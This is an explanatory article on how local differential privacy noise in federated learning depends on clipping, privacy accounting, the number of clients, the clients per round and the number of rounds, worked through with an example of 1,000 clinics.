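# How the number of clients, clients per round and training iterations set the noise for local differential privacy in federated learning

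## What does local differential privacy protect in federated learning, and where does the noise go?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change and sends that change, its update, to a server. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends it back. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) dates the term to 2016 and describes its use in Google's phone keyboard. By 2019, others had proposed using it in fields including medicine and insurance.

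In federated learning, clients keep their records and send model updates to a server, but an update can reveal the records used to compute it. Local differential privacy protects those records, even from the server, by having each client add random noise to its update before sending it. The noise makes the model worse. The amount a client must add depends on how many records it holds and how often it sends updates during training. The amount that reaches the shared model depends on how many clients send updates in the same round.

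### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. The gradient for a record is another list of d numbers, each describing how the model's error on that record would change if the corresponding parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error.

Avent and colleagues break a federated round into five steps. The server selects some clients and then sends them the current model. Each selected client computes an update from its own records. The server averages the updates and then applies the average to the model. In the widely used Federated Averaging, a client takes several gradient steps on its own data before it replies. In the simpler FedSGD, it computes and sends one gradient. A typical phone application draws 50 to 5,000 devices a round from a population of at least a million and runs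 for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A collaboration between organisations typically has between 2 and 100 clients.

Suppose that N = 1,000 clinics train a model together and each holds n = 500 patient records. In each of T = 200 rounds, the server picks K = 100 clinics, and each of them sends back one gradient computed over all its records. If the server picks every clinic equally often, each one replies KT/N = 20 times.

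Without noise, those replies can expose a client's records. An update is computed from the records, so an attacker can try to work backwards to them. One method starts from invented inputs, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the gradient the client sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces the spread of such attacks from single examples to large batches, to text and to leakage that builds up over several rounds. Other attacks solve for the inputs directly. One of these, in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, by observing a single round of FedSGD on an honestly trained network. But in *Practical Feasibility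 of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), three object-detection systems all resisted reconstruction when clients trained in the usual mode, and resistance grew as the systems came closer to what companies deploy. That evaluation covered attacks that search for matching inputs, so it gives little reassurance about attacks that solve for them. The main reason for wanting a guarantee that holds against all attacks is that a client cannot know which one it will face.

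### A limit on how far the odds can move

Differential privacy (DP) supplies such a guarantee. In the standard definition, which Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, trace to Cynthia Dwork and co-authors in 2006, a randomised procedure M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

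P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^epsilon × P[M(D′) in S] + delta.

Neighbouring datasets differ only in the protected item, such as one patient's record. Epsilon and delta make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

The inequality limits how much a message can change an observer's beliefs. For example, an observer might know 499 of a clinic's 500 records and want to know whether the last patient has diabetes. Before the clinic sends anything, the observer considers both answers equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1. Leaving delta aside, a message with epsilon = 1 can multiply those odds by at most e, about 2.72, so the observer ends up at most 73% sure. An observer who started at 1% ends at no more than 2.7%. With epsilon = 10, which Karmitsa and colleagues describe as a common relaxation in deep learning, the odds can grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the formal guarantee rules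 out very little.

The oldest procedure of this kind uses coin flips. For example, a survey asks whether you have ever cheated in an exam. You flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who cheated says yes with probability 0.75, and someone who did not says yes with probability 0.25. A yes is three times as likely if the person cheated, so epsilon is ln 3, about 1.1.

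Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that break the epsilon limit. Karmitsa and colleagues point out that if delta is larger than 1/n, a procedure can satisfy differential privacy even though it picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes all of that person's data. For a clinic with 500 records, 1/n is 0.002. The clinics therefore set delta to 0.00001, which is 200 times smaller, and epsilon to 1. These values apply to everything a clinic sends over the whole training run.

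### Whom the client has to trust

A designer chooses what to hide (a single record or a client's whole dataset) and whom to hide it from. The following combinations matter most here.

| Guarantee | What stays hidden | Who cannot learn it | Who adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | One client's dataset or one record, as the designer chooses | Anyone who sees only the released models | The server |
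| Client-level local DP | A client's whole dataset | Anyone outside the client, the server included | The client |
| Record-level local DP | Any one record in a client's dataset | Anyone outside the client, the server included | The client |

Under central DP, the server receives the exact updates, so clients have to trust it. The usual algorithm is DP-FedAvg, which *DP-LAC* (2026) describes as background. DP-FedAvg limits the length of each client's update, then adds noise once to the sum. The noise can be small because adding it once covers the whole round. However, this doesn't protect the updates from a dishonest or hacked server, which sees them before the noise is added.

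Local DP removes the need to trust whoever collects the data, but it reduces accuracy. Karmitsa and colleagues illustrate the central and local models with a health survey of 1,000 people, 600 of whom have some condition. In the central model, a trusted agency counts the true answers and publishes a slightly noisy total, such as 598 or 603. In the local model, respondents use the coin and about 550 say yes. The analyst subtracts the 250 yeses expected from random answers, doubles the remainder and gets roughly 600. At the same epsilon of ln 3, the typical error is 1.3 people for the agency and 27 for the coin method. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one intermediate arrangement, in which a shuffler passes on the messages in batches. It needs less noise than the local model but more than the central one.

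In the survey, each person sends one answer, and "local" privacy protects that answer. A client in federated learning sends a summary of hundreds of records, so "local" can have two meanings. The strict definition requires the inequality to hold for any two inputs. *FLAME* (2020) treats the client's local update as the input. Under this guarantee, called client-level local DP, the noisy message must look nearly the same whether the clinic's patients are all healthy or all ill.

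*Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) argues that this is the wrong target for hospitals. Patients generally trust their own hospital with their records but have less reason to trust the other hospitals or a server run by someone else. The definition that fits this setting, which the paper calls inter-silo record-level DP, requires the full transcript of one client's messages to satisfy the inequality when one record changes, whatever the other clients send. Further processing of a differentially private output reveals nothing more about the data, so the server cannot weaken this guarantee, and the averaged model that goes back to the other hospitals has the same protection.

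Many papers use "local DP" to mean a record-level guarantee. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines LDP over datasets that differ by one sample. *PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "record-level local differential privacy". Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, call it "overly simplistic and inaccurate" to label every system without a trusted server as local DP, since a client can itself be the trusted keeper of other people's data. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Privacy-Utility Balance in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) uses "user-level" to mean that the server adds the noise and "sample-level" to mean that the clients do. This is misleading because where the noise is added does not determine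 what it hides, and a client can add enough to hide its whole dataset. The reliable way to tell what a paper's guarantee protects is to check which datasets the paper counts as neighbours.

Record-level protection does not hide everything about a client. Zhou and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, and they state that this server sees which clients take part in each round. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) also aims to protect records but not participation, both from such a server and from an outsider who intercepts the updates. The updates can also reveal patterns across a clinic's whole dataset, such as an unusually high share of diabetic patients, because no single record is responsible for them.

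Protection is also weaker for a person with several records. For k records, Karmitsa and colleagues give the limits as k × epsilon and k × e^(k × epsilon) × delta. If the guarantee for one record is an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, a patient with five records in the same clinic has an epsilon of 5 and a delta of about 0.007. Analyses usually assume that each record belongs to exactly one client, as *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) does explicitly. If two clinics hold the same patient's record, both send noisy messages based on it, and the two epsilons add up.

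### Clipping and sensitivity

To hide a record, the noise must be large compared with the difference the record could make. Sensitivity is the name for that difference: the greatest distance between the outputs from two neighbouring datasets. For raw gradients it has no upper limit, since one bizarre record can produce a gradient of any length. The client therefore clips. It computes the gradient g of each record separately, and if g is longer than a fixed clipping norm C, scales it down to length C:

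clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g).

The client then averages the n clipped gradients. Swapping one record for another changes one gradient in the average. The old and new gradients each have length at most C and in the worst case point in opposite directions, so the sum changes by at most 2C and the average by at most 2C/n. With C = 1 and n = 500, a clinic's sensitivity is 0.004.

When the protection covers a whole client, the largest possible change in the average is no longer divided by the number of records. Replacing all 500 records at once can turn the average from a vector of length C into its exact opposite, a change of 2C, or 2 for the clinics.

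Clipping each record's contribution before averaging lets the sensitivity be divided by n, the number of local records. If a client instead trains first and then clips the finished update to length C, the sensitivity to one record can only be bounded by 2C without further argument. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2019) limits the length of the trained parameters to C and derives a sensitivity of 2C divided by the size of the smallest local dataset. This requires the upload to behave like an average of separate contributions from the records. A single full-batch gradient is such an average. This is less clear after several local steps, because changing a record alters the first step and therefore the starting point of every later step.

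The definition of neighbouring datasets can also change the noise by a factor of two. In *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), neighbouring datasets have the same size and differ in one replaced record, which is the convention behind 2C/n. Other authors add or remove a record, which changes the sum by at most C. Zhou and colleagues scale their noise to C divided by the batch size, and the replacement convention would double it. Karmitsa and colleagues estimate that a replacement guarantee is roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same epsilon, so the guarantees in two papers that both report epsilon = 1 may differ by that much because of the definition alone.

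The client must add more noise when the clipping threshold C is larger, but if C is too low, the client shortens so many gradients that their average no longer points in the right direction.

### How much noise

Two distributions do most of the work. The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to every parameter from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with exponential tails, with scale

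b = L1 sensitivity / epsilon

and standard deviation b × sqrt(2). It gives the guarantee with delta = 0 for any epsilon above zero. L1 sensitivity measures the change in the output by adding up the absolute changes in all d parameters.

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation

sigma = L2 sensitivity × sqrt(2 ln(1.25/delta)) / epsilon.

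L2 sensitivity is ordinary distance, the kind that clipping controls. This mechanism needs a delta above zero, and the formula comes with a condition that many users overlook. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, stress that the classical theorem covers only epsilon strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that for large epsilon the noise can never be smaller than sensitivity / sqrt(2 × epsilon). At delta = 0.00001 the classical formula drops below that floor once epsilon passes about 47, and anyone who applies it there adds too little noise. They also give a condition that is exact for every epsilon. Writing s for sigma divided by the sensitivity, the guarantee holds if and only if

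Φ(1/(2s) − epsilon × s) − e^epsilon × Φ(−1/(2s) − epsilon × s) ≤ delta,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. No neat formula gives s from this, but a computer finds it at once.

For rough calculations it is easier to drop the 1.25, which hardly matters when delta is tiny, and use the leading-order formula, sensitivity × sqrt(2 ln(1/delta)) / epsilon. With delta = 0.00001 the square root is 4.80. If a clinic spent its entire budget on a single reply, the noise on each parameter would have a standard deviation of

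0.004 × 4.80 / 1 ≈ 0.019.

Since epsilon = 1 lies just outside the range of the classical theorem, the result has to be checked against the exact condition. That condition requires a noise standard deviation of 3.73 times the sensitivity, or 0.0149, so the leading-order figure is sufficient but nearly 30% higher than necessary. The excess is tolerable in a calculation meant to show how noise changes with N, K and T, but a real deployment should avoid it.

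With Gaussian noise, the failure that delta allows for is also milder than in the procedure that publishes a random patient's record. A message's privacy loss is the logarithm of the factor by which it shifts the odds, and Balle and Wang note that under Gaussian noise this loss follows a bell curve. At a noise level of 0.019, the loss averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.21, even for the pair of records that moves the update furthest. A loss above 1 is more than four and a half standard deviations above that average, and losses that do exceed 1 typically do so only slightly.

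The clinics would have to add much more noise if they used Laplace instead of Gaussian noise. Clipping limits the L2 norm of a change, but when the change is spread evenly over d parameters, its L1 norm is sqrt(d) times larger. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the L1 sensitivity is 0.4 and the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 per parameter, about 30 times that of the Gaussian noise. By the leading-order formula, Laplace noise is smaller only for models with fewer than a dozen parameters.

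Whether noise of 0.019 per parameter is large depends on the number of parameters, d. A clinic's true update has length at most 1. With 10,000 parameters, independent noise of 0.019 on each adds up to a vector of length 1.9, about twice the length of the longest possible update. Averaging the 100 replies in a round cancels part of this noise. But each clinic replies about 20 times, and its privacy budget must cover all 20 replies, which increases the noise in each one.

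Client-level protection uses the same formula with a sensitivity of 2 in place of 0.004:

2 × 4.80 / 1 ≈ 9.6 per parameter.

The client-level noise is 500 times the record-level noise because the clinic has n = 500 records. A clinic with 5,000 records would need a tenth as much record-level noise but the same client-level noise. The client-level noise of 9.6 on a single parameter is almost ten times the maximum length of the whole update.

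Lowy and Razaviyayn observe that a record-level guarantee with small enough epsilon and delta implies a client-level one, but this route takes more noise than hiding the whole client directly. To reach epsilon = 1 for all 500 records together, the clinic would have to set the record-level epsilon to 0.002 and, by the group formula, cut delta to about 0.000000007. The noise would then be about 12 per parameter.

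*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) describes client-level DP as the stricter guarantee. This strictness is useful for phones because all the records on a phone usually belong to one person, and a record-level epsilon of 1 would leave that person's data as a whole almost unprotected. In a clinic, the 500 records belong to up to 500 people, and record-level DP can hide each record with one five-hundredth of the noise that client-level DP needs.

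## Why does more training require more noise from each client?

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.019 per parameter is enough to protect a clinic that replies once. If the clinic sent the same update 20 times, with fresh noise of that size each time, an observer could average the 20 messages. Averaging would leave the update unchanged but reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.019 / sqrt(20), or about 0.004, which is roughly the change that one patient's record can make. To keep the average as noisy as a single protected reply, the clinic has to add sqrt(20), or about 4.5, times as much noise to each message, or 0.086 per parameter.

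In real training the model changes between rounds, so the clinic's 20 updates differ. But they all come from the same 500 records, and each gives an observer a little more evidence about every patient. Composition describes how these privacy losses add up, and a privacy accountant is a method for calculating the total. Depending on the accountant, the clinics need between 0.067 and 0.50 of noise per parameter for the same replies and the same guarantee.

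### Adding up the worst cases

The simplest accounting method is basic composition. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that m messages that each satisfy (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy together satisfy it with m × epsilon and m × delta. When delta is zero, this is because each message can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^epsilon, so m messages can multiply them by at most e^(m × epsilon).

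To stay within a total epsilon of 1 and delta of 0.00001, a clinic that replies 20 times must give each reply an epsilon of 0.05 and a delta of 0.0000005. The classical Gaussian formula then requires noise of

0.004 × sqrt(2 ln(1.25/0.0000005)) / 0.05 ≈ 0.43 per parameter.

Under this rule, the noise grows slightly faster than in proportion to m, because the clinic has to divide delta as well as epsilon.

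Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that basic composition is the best general rule when delta is zero. His example is a series of Laplace-noised answers that all shift in the same direction when one person's data changes. The total loss can then reach the full m × epsilon, but only if all m noise draws are positive, which happens with probability 2^−m. For 20 replies this is about one in a million, a tenth of the failure probability that the clinics already accept by setting delta to 0.00001. Basic composition therefore makes the clinics add noise to protect against an event that delta could cover.

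### The square-root law

A message's privacy loss is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes an observer's odds about a patient. The loss is positive if the message moves the observer towards the truth and negative if it moves them away, so the random parts of the loss partly cancel over many messages.

With Gaussian noise the calculation is exact. Steinke shows that for the pair of datasets that is easiest to tell apart, the loss from one reply follows a bell curve with mean rho and variance 2 × rho, where

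rho = sensitivity² / (2 sigma²).

The privacy losses from m replies add up, so the total follows a bell curve with mean m × rho and variance 2m × rho. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of m. When the loss per reply is small, the standard deviation is much larger than the mean, so it determines how much noise the client needs.

Concentrated differential privacy uses rho as its unit of cost. Costs add across replies, and a total cost of rho guarantees

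epsilon = rho + 2 × sqrt(rho × ln(1/delta)).

For a small epsilon the lone rho hardly matters. Dropping it leaves a total allowance of rho = epsilon² / (4 ln(1/delta)), which is 0.0217 for the clinics. Setting m × sensitivity² / (2 sigma²) equal to that allowance and solving for sigma gives

per-client noise = sensitivity × sqrt(2 m ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

With m = 1, this is the leading-order formula for a single reply. With m = 20, it gives 0.004 × sqrt(2 × 20 × 11.5) / 1 ≈ 0.086. A clinic that kept the standalone rho term in the conversion would need 0.088, while the exact condition for Gaussian noise requires only 0.067. The simple formula therefore gives enough noise here, but nearly 30% more than necessary.

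The exact condition for a single reply also applies to 20 replies, because the 20 messages can be treated as one list of 20d numbers. Replacing a record moves each message by at most 0.004, so by Pythagoras it moves the whole list by at most sqrt(20) × 0.004, about 0.018. The privacy loss from 20 replies is therefore exactly the same as from one reply with that larger sensitivity.

Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in 2019, expresses the same fact as a guessing game. Telling two neighbouring datasets apart is no easier for an observer than distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are separated by sqrt(m) × sensitivity / sigma standard deviations. This distance is 0.21 for clinics that add noise of 0.086, so an observer who starts at even odds and guesses as well as possible will be right about 54% of the time. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential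 Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits Dong and colleagues with a result resembling the central limit theorem, under which many small losses combine into nearly this form even when the individual messages are not Gaussian.

In federated learning, each reply depends on earlier ones, because the server uses a clinic's reply in round 6 to build the model that the clinic receives in round 7. Steinke proves that the privacy losses still add, because each reply has fresh noise and clipping limits what it can reveal, whichever model the client receives. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a dishonest server. Its bound holds for any sequence of models the server sends, provided the server knows nothing about the client's data beyond what the noisy replies reveal.

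Better privacy accounting cannot remove the square root in general. Steinke presents a lower bound for procedures that publish k averages over the data of n people. When k is large enough relative to n, the typical error is at least of the order of sqrt(k) / (n × epsilon), no matter how the procedure adds noise.

### Budgets as sums of 1/variance

Each reply uses sensitivity² / (2 sigma²) of a client's privacy allowance. If its sensitivity stays fixed, a client can vary the noise from reply to reply, and any schedule with the same sum of 1/sigma² over all its replies uses the same total allowance. The clinics' allowance limits this sum to about 2,714, which 20 replies with noise of 0.086 use up.

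Ten replies with noise of 0.12 and ten with noise of 0.070 also use up the allowed total of 2,714. Replies with less noise use more of it. If a clinic sent one reply with noise of 0.020, that reply would take 2,500, and the other 19 would need noise of about 0.30 each. The rule determines which noise schedules a client can use, but not whether an uneven schedule trains a better model.

Training for longer raises a client's noise only because the client replies more often. The formula depends on m, the number of replies the client sends, and not on the number of rounds T. If every clinic replied in all 200 rounds, m would be 200 and the noise would rise to 0.27. At a fixed privacy budget, four times as many replies require twice the noise.

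### What a loose accountant costs

The theorem that first brought the square root into composition is advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010. As *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states it, m messages that each have an epsilon of epsilon₀ and a delta of delta₀ together have

epsilon = sqrt(2 m ln(1/delta′)) × epsilon₀ + m × epsilon₀ × (e^epsilon₀ − 1)

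and a total delta of m × delta₀ + delta′, where the client may choose the extra allowance delta′. The theorem applies to any kind of noise. For a small epsilon₀ the square-root term dominates, but it comes with a large constant. If the clinics reserve half their delta for delta′, then sqrt(2 × 20 × ln(200,000)) is 22, which is worse than the 20 that they would get by simply adding. Advanced composition starts to help only beyond about 25 replies.

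| Accountant | Noise for 20 replies | Noise for 200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 0.43 | 4.7 |
| Advanced composition (with Steinke's slightly smaller second term) | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Square-root formula for Gaussian noise | 0.086 | 0.27 |
| Exact condition for Gaussian noise | 0.067 | 0.21 |

Ten times as many replies raise the noise elevenfold under basic composition and between three and four times under the other formulas. Advanced composition still requires much more noise than the Gaussian formulas because, like basic composition, it describes each message by only two numbers, epsilon₀ and delta₀. Its bound must therefore cover the worst procedure that fits those numbers, which reveals everything with probability delta₀. Gaussian noise never does this, so a client that describes its replies only by epsilon₀ and delta₀ adds more noise than it needs.

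*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the best possible composition rule when only each message's epsilon and delta are known. In the examples in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015), advanced composition gave a total epsilon 30–40% above the best possible value. Even with the best rule, the clinics would need several times the noise that the Gaussian formulas require.

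Modern privacy accountants use more information about the noise. Rényi differential privacy tracks an average of the exponentiated privacy loss. This average multiplies across replies, so its logarithm adds. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016 for training neural networks, is an earlier name for the same idea. More recent numerical accountants compute the whole distribution of the total loss. Steinke notes that they can come arbitrarily close to the true value, so a deployment that uses one can avoid most of the extra noise that the closed formulas require.

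### Using a random part of a client's records

A client need not use every record in every reply. It can draw a random batch containing a share q of its records, and a record outside the batch leaves no trace in that message. Observers don't know which records the client drew. That doubt strengthens the guarantee for every record, including those that were in the batch. This is one form of amplification. Steinke shows that if a message satisfies (epsilon, delta) for the records in the batch, it satisfies

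ln(1 + q × (e^epsilon − 1)) and q × delta

for the client's dataset as a whole. With q = 0.1, an epsilon of 0.5 becomes 0.063.

Sampling records amplifies privacy even against the server because the client draws the batch itself and keeps the draw secret. In contrast, the server usually picks the clients and so knows which ones replied. The draw also has to vary which records are used, not just whether any are used. Steinke gives the counterexample of a client that uses all its records with probability q and none otherwise. Anyone who sees a message built from data then knows that every record went into it, so the sampling gives no meaningful amplification.

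Amplification sounds like a way to cut the noise, but a smaller batch also has a larger sensitivity. If the client clips each record's gradient and averages over qn records, replacing a record in the batch changes the average by up to 2C/(qn), which is 1/q times the 2C/n for the full dataset. Steinke's bound on the total epsilon after T sampled steps is of the order of

q × (sensitivity / sigma) × sqrt(T × ln(1/delta)).

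The q in this expression cancels the 1/q in the sensitivity, so sampling records saves the client computing time, but it still needs about as much noise as it would if it used all of them.

Even this cancellation holds only while the noise is well above the sensitivity. Suppose a clinic used 25 of its 500 records in each reply. Its sensitivity would be 0.08, so noise of 0.086 would barely exceed it. A message that contained an unusual record could then stand out from one that did not. Keeping the batch secret would hide much less, so the clinic would need more noise than 0.086. With so few records and only 20 replies, the clinic adds the least noise by using all 500 records every time.

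### A bound for federated training with sampled records

Kim, Günlü and Schaefer (2021), in *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy*, combine record sampling and composition in a single bound for FedSGD. In their model every client replies in every round, so m = T. A client samples its records with probability q, computes the average gradient of the sample, clips that average to length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation C × sigma. They prove that the client's T replies satisfy (epsilon, delta) if sigma² is at least

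(4q²T / (1 − q)) × [ (2/epsilon²) ln(1/delta) + 1/epsilon − (2/epsilon²) × (ln(2 ln(1/delta)) + 1 − ln epsilon) ],

plus a remainder that vanishes as delta shrinks.

The first term in the brackets reproduces the square-root law, since it makes the variance proportional to T. The 4 comes from the squared sensitivity, (2C)², and the factor q²/(1 − q) accounts for sampling. The subtracted term lowers the noise and comes from a tighter conversion of Rényi DP into an epsilon and a delta, which Asoodeh and colleagues published in 2020.

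The bound has three conditions. Sigma must be at least 1, q must be below 1/(16 × sigma), and epsilon must exceed

2 ln(1/delta) × max(delta, 1/(sigma² × ln(1/(q × sigma)))).

Together, the first two conditions require q to be below 1/16, so a clinic with 500 records could use batches of at most 31. A client that wants larger batches needs a different privacy accountant. Sigma also cannot fall below 1 under this bound, even with a larger privacy budget.

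Kim and colleagues clip the batch's average gradient as a whole, so their sensitivity is 2C whatever the batch size, and the bound's factor of q² does not cancel as it does with per-record clipping. At the same budget, this takes about qn times as much noise as clipping each record's gradient separately, or about 25 times as much for a batch of 25 records.

Kim and colleagues compared accountants by the utility each could guarantee for a model trained on a smooth and strongly convex problem. They defined utility as 1 divided by the gap between the expected final loss and the best achievable loss, so higher is better. They assumed 100 clients, 10,000 parameters, q = 0.001 and delta = 0.0001. At an epsilon of 0.3 after 70,000 iterations, the guaranteed utility was 25.83 with the sharper conversion, 10.79 with the moments accountant, 1.40 with the theorem of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, and 0.22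 with advanced composition. Their bound on the communication each client needs was also about 60% higher with the worst accountant than with the best, because looser accountants lead to noisier gradients, which are harder to compress.

The paper's ranking of the accountants is more trustworthy than its utility values. Putting the same parameters into its printed formulas, with natural logarithms, gives utilities of about 1.06, 0.48 and 0.14 for the three best accountants. These differ from the published values, but the order is the same, and the sharper conversion is still a little more than twice as good as the moments accountant. Both sets of values are guarantees computed from formulas, not results of training runs.

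The bound also limits the benefit of longer training. The noise variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and the utility guarantee levels off as T increases. Running as many rounds as possible is therefore not necessarily the best choice.

### Fixed batches and irregular participation

Accountants for sampled records usually assume Poisson sampling, in which each record enters the batch independently with probability q. The batch size then varies from step to step, and so does the memory the client's computer needs. Behnia and colleagues argue that this excludes hospitals with modest equipment. In their test with 30,000 images per client and a batch size of 128, memory use reached 46 GB with the two standard accountants. Their accountant, L-RDP, works with fixed-size batches and kept memory use at 14 GB.

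Fixed-size batches require more noise than Poisson sampling because a record that enters the batch pushes another one out. This replacement has twice the sensitivity of the single addition or removal in Poisson sampling. Behnia and colleagues report that L-RDP needs roughly twice the noise of the standard accountants.

They describe the resulting loss of accuracy as around 1%, but it was larger in some of their experiments, all of which used ten clients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a model trained with L-RDP at an epsilon of 6 reached 82.3% accuracy, against 84.1% with the standard accountants. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the figures were 84.8% and about 86.8%. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the gap was half a point or less. The gaps narrowed as epsilon grew. The smallest epsilon tested was 2, so clinics with an epsilon of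 1 and only 500 records each should expect to lose more accuracy.

L-RDP also tracks each client's privacy loss separately, adding to the total only when that client replies. Any local guarantee needs this because clients rarely participate equally. If the server drew 100 of the 1,000 clinics at random in each round, a clinic would reply 20 times on average, but more than ten clinics would probably reply 30 times or more. At noise of 0.086, a clinic that replied 30 times would have an epsilon of about 1.2. It can avoid this by counting its replies and stopping after 20, or by planning for 30 replies from the start and adding noise of 0.105 to each.

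### When a paper states epsilon per round

A reported epsilon may cover a whole training run or a single round, and the difference can be large. The experiments in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* run for 150 rounds with per-round epsilons from 0.01 to 0.2. Unlike some papers, it gives the formula for the total epsilon and lists the totals beside its results.

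A reader can work out the total in three steps if the clients used Gaussian noise, set it with the classical formula and replied with all their records:

1. Recover the ratio of noise to sensitivity, s = sqrt(2 ln(1.25/delta₀)) / epsilon₀, from the per-round epsilon₀ and delta₀. For 0.2 and 0.00001, s is 24.2.
2. Add up the cost of m replies, rho = m / (2s²). For 150 replies, rho is 0.128.
3. Convert with epsilon = rho + 2 × sqrt(rho × ln(1/delta)). With delta at 0.00001, the total is about 2.6.

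Simple addition would have given 30. As a quick check, the total is close to epsilon₀ × sqrt(m) when epsilon₀ is small and the per-round and overall deltas are equal, which gives 2.4 here. By the same conversion, if each clinic uses an epsilon of 1 for every reply, the total after 20 replies is about 4.9. An observer's odds can then grow by a factor of about 130, compared with 2.7 for the intended total of 1. Clinics that keep to that total could truthfully report an epsilon of about 0.23 per reply, which sounds much stricter than the overall guarantee is.

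Some papers err towards caution instead. Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens (2024), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (a different paper from the 2019 one with the same title), split a total epsilon of 10, 50 or 100 equally across 30 rounds, which is basic composition. With a total of 10, each round gets 0.33, but if the rounds behave like Gaussian replies, the true total is closer to 2 than to 10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from more than 95% without privacy to about 75% with it. With a tighter accountant, the clients could have added much less noise for the same stated budget, so the experiment probably overstates the accuracy lost at an epsilon of 10.

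## Does having more clients reduce the noise?

Each clinic adds noise of 0.086 to every parameter. This amount depends on the clinic's own clipping norm, privacy budget, and number of records and replies, but not on the number of clients, N. A clinic has to add the same noise in a study of 100 clinics as in a study of a million, because the guarantee must hold against a server that reads each clinic's message separately. Other clinics' noise does not hide a record from that server.

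Extra clients help later, when the server averages the replies. Each noise draw is independent, so the draws partly cancel. The sum of K draws has a standard deviation sqrt(K) times that of one draw, and dividing the sum by K gives

averaged noise = per-client noise / sqrt(K).

Averaging the updates of K = 100 clinics reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter from 0.086 to 0.0086. In a model with 10,000 parameters, this shortens the noise vector from 8.6 to 0.86, just below the maximum length of a clinic's update.

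### What a trusted server would save

A trusted server would add noise only once per round, to the average of the K updates. One record can change that average by at most 2C/(nK), which is 0.00004 for 100 clinics with 500 records each. For the same 20 replies and the same privacy budget, the server would need to add noise of 0.00086, a tenth of the noise left in the average when each clinic adds its own.

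The trusted server's noise falls as 1/K, while the averaged local noise falls only as 1/sqrt(K). The local noise is therefore sqrt(K) times larger, and this ratio grows as more clients reply. To reduce the noise to 0.00086 without a trusted server, the clinics would need 10,000 replies per round instead of 100.

The same gap appears in epsilon if the noise stays fixed. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, points out that a local budget of epsilon for each participant corresponds to a central budget of about epsilon divided by the square root of the number of participants. For the clinics, epsilon is about 0.1 against an outsider who sees only the averaged models, and 1 against the server. Cyffers concludes that nobody should dismiss a locally private algorithm because its epsilon is larger by that factor. This is fair when comparing protection against outsiders,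 but a clinic that distrusts the server still has to judge the local epsilon.

Clients can also split the smaller, central amount of noise among themselves. In *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026), each client adds just enough for the combined noise to match what a trusted server would add, so accuracy does not depend on the number of clients. The paper compares this with a 2020 method by Grammenos and co-authors for finding the main directions in which data vary, in which every client protects its own result before the server merges them. That method's error rose as the number of clients grew from 4 to 16. With split noise, however, each clinic would add noise of only 0.0086, and if the server read a single clinic's 20 replies, that clinic's epsilon would be above 10. Splitting the noise therefore requires a way to keep the server from reading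 individual messages.

### New records or the same records in smaller pieces

Having more clients can mean having more data. Suppose 9,000 clinics with 500 records each join the original 1,000, and the server still picks 10% of them per round. Each clinic still replies 20 times with noise of 0.086, but the server now averages 1,000 replies per round instead of 100, so the noise in the average falls from 0.0086 to 0.0027.

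Having more clients can also mean splitting the same data among more of them. If 10,000 clients share the original 500,000 records, each holds 50. One record then has ten times as much influence on its client's update, so the sensitivity rises from 0.004 to 0.04 and the per-client noise from 0.086 to 0.86. Averaging ten times as many updates reduces the noise by only a factor of sqrt(10), so the averaged noise is about 3.2 times as high as before.

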